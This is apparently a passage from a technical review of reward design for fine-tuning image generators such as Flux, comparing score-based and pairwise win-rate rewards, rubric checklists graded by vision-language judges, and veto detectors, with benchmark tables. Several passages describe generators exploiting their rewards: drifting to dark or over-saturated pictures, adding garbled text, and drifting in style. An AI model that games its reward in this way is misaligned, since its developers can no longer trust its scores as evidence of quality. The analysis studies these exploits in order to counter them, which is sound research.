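$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ beats } x_j]$$

GRPO then normalises these win rates as it would scores. With groups of eight, the comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. This changes how training uses the scores but leaves the scorer itself the same. UniGenBench is their own set of 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the images generated from them.

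| Reward for Flux.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

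Converting the scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, so the way training uses a reward matters. But most of the improvement on UniGenBench came from switching to a model that compares pictures directly. The last two columns are weak evidence of quality, since the over-saturated HPS v2 model beat the original on both.

The explanation is also incomplete, because win rates don't stop small gaps in score from having large effects. Four pictures with scores of 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 7.5 have win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which normalise to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.05 give the same advantages.

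Win rates don't reward a picture for beating the others by a wider margin. With raw scores, an outlier in a group of eight can have an advantage of up to 2.65, whereas with win rates the top picture in a consistent ranking gets 1.53. Training therefore rewards extreme pictures less, which may be why the drift slowed.

Win rates also can't correct a consistent bias. If the judge always prefers the more vivid picture, the most vivid one wins every comparison. Wang and colleagues tested robustness by reversing 10% of verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This test is mild because random reversals change an expected win rate of $w$ to $0.1+0.8w$, which preserves the order of the pictures, and normalisation largely restores the spread. The reversals might resemble the errors of careless raters, but they don't test the effect of a shared taste for vivid colour.

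### Checklists and vision-language judges

A checklist, or rubric, falls between a hand-designed rule and an overall preference score. For each prompt, Feng and colleagues have OpenAI's o4-mini write criteria on things such as object counts, positions, text and realism, and then choose the 10 most important. The same model judges whether each picture meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met. A developer can see which criteria a picture failed and change the list.

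On GenEval, this reward raised the score of a generator with 3.8 billion parameters from 76.2% to 84.7%. Training with CLIP scores, HPS v2 or UnifiedReward instead raised it to between 80% and 81%. A smaller generator also improved overall, from 52.4% to 60.1%, but did not get better at counting. This comparison favours rubrics because GenEval tests the same kinds of requirement that rubrics list.

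*WeLM-Image* writes its rubric before seeing any pictures, so that every picture for a prompt is judged by the same standard. This makes the comparison fair, but a rubric written in advance can't include faults that nobody expected.

The judge can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues had five people check 400 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on whether a picture met a specific requirement. Gemini matched the majority 83% of the time, while agreement among the people was 92%. A generator trained on such verdicts could learn to exploit the mistakes.

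Ban and colleagues tested rubrics and preferences separately and together on Flux.2-dev. As before, the figures are win rates against the original model:

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus checks for unwanted additions on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
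| The same, plus vetoes for known exploits | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Used alone, the checklist washed out detail and lost requested styles and scenery, so it could not replace a preference model. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because each rewards qualities that the other neglects.

The vetoes came from a review of 205 failures by the best model trained without them. Two exploits kept recurring: unrequested garbled text, and photographic pictures in response to prompts for illustrations. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each. The second detector compares the new picture with one from the original model, because a single picture may not show that the style has drifted.

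The vetoes only subtract points, so a picture earns nothing extra for avoiding an exploit. When Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward, Gemini's win rate was only 52.6%. Even the model trained with vetoes wasn't clearly better than the one trained without detectors, so the detectors may have helped mainly by producing a second model worth averaging with the first.

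This process also uses feedback on the current model's pictures, but it turns that feedback into new rules between training runs. In blind votes on Arena, the final Flux.2-dev model was rated 1202 and the original 1133, so people should prefer the final model about 60% of the time. The votes are much better evidence than the AI judges' verdicts. However, the preference model learned from earlier votes on the same site, so a flaw that Arena's users tend to overlook would affect neither the reward nor the final rating. People also voted only on finished models, after an AI judge had chosen the checkpoints, so their votes can't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.
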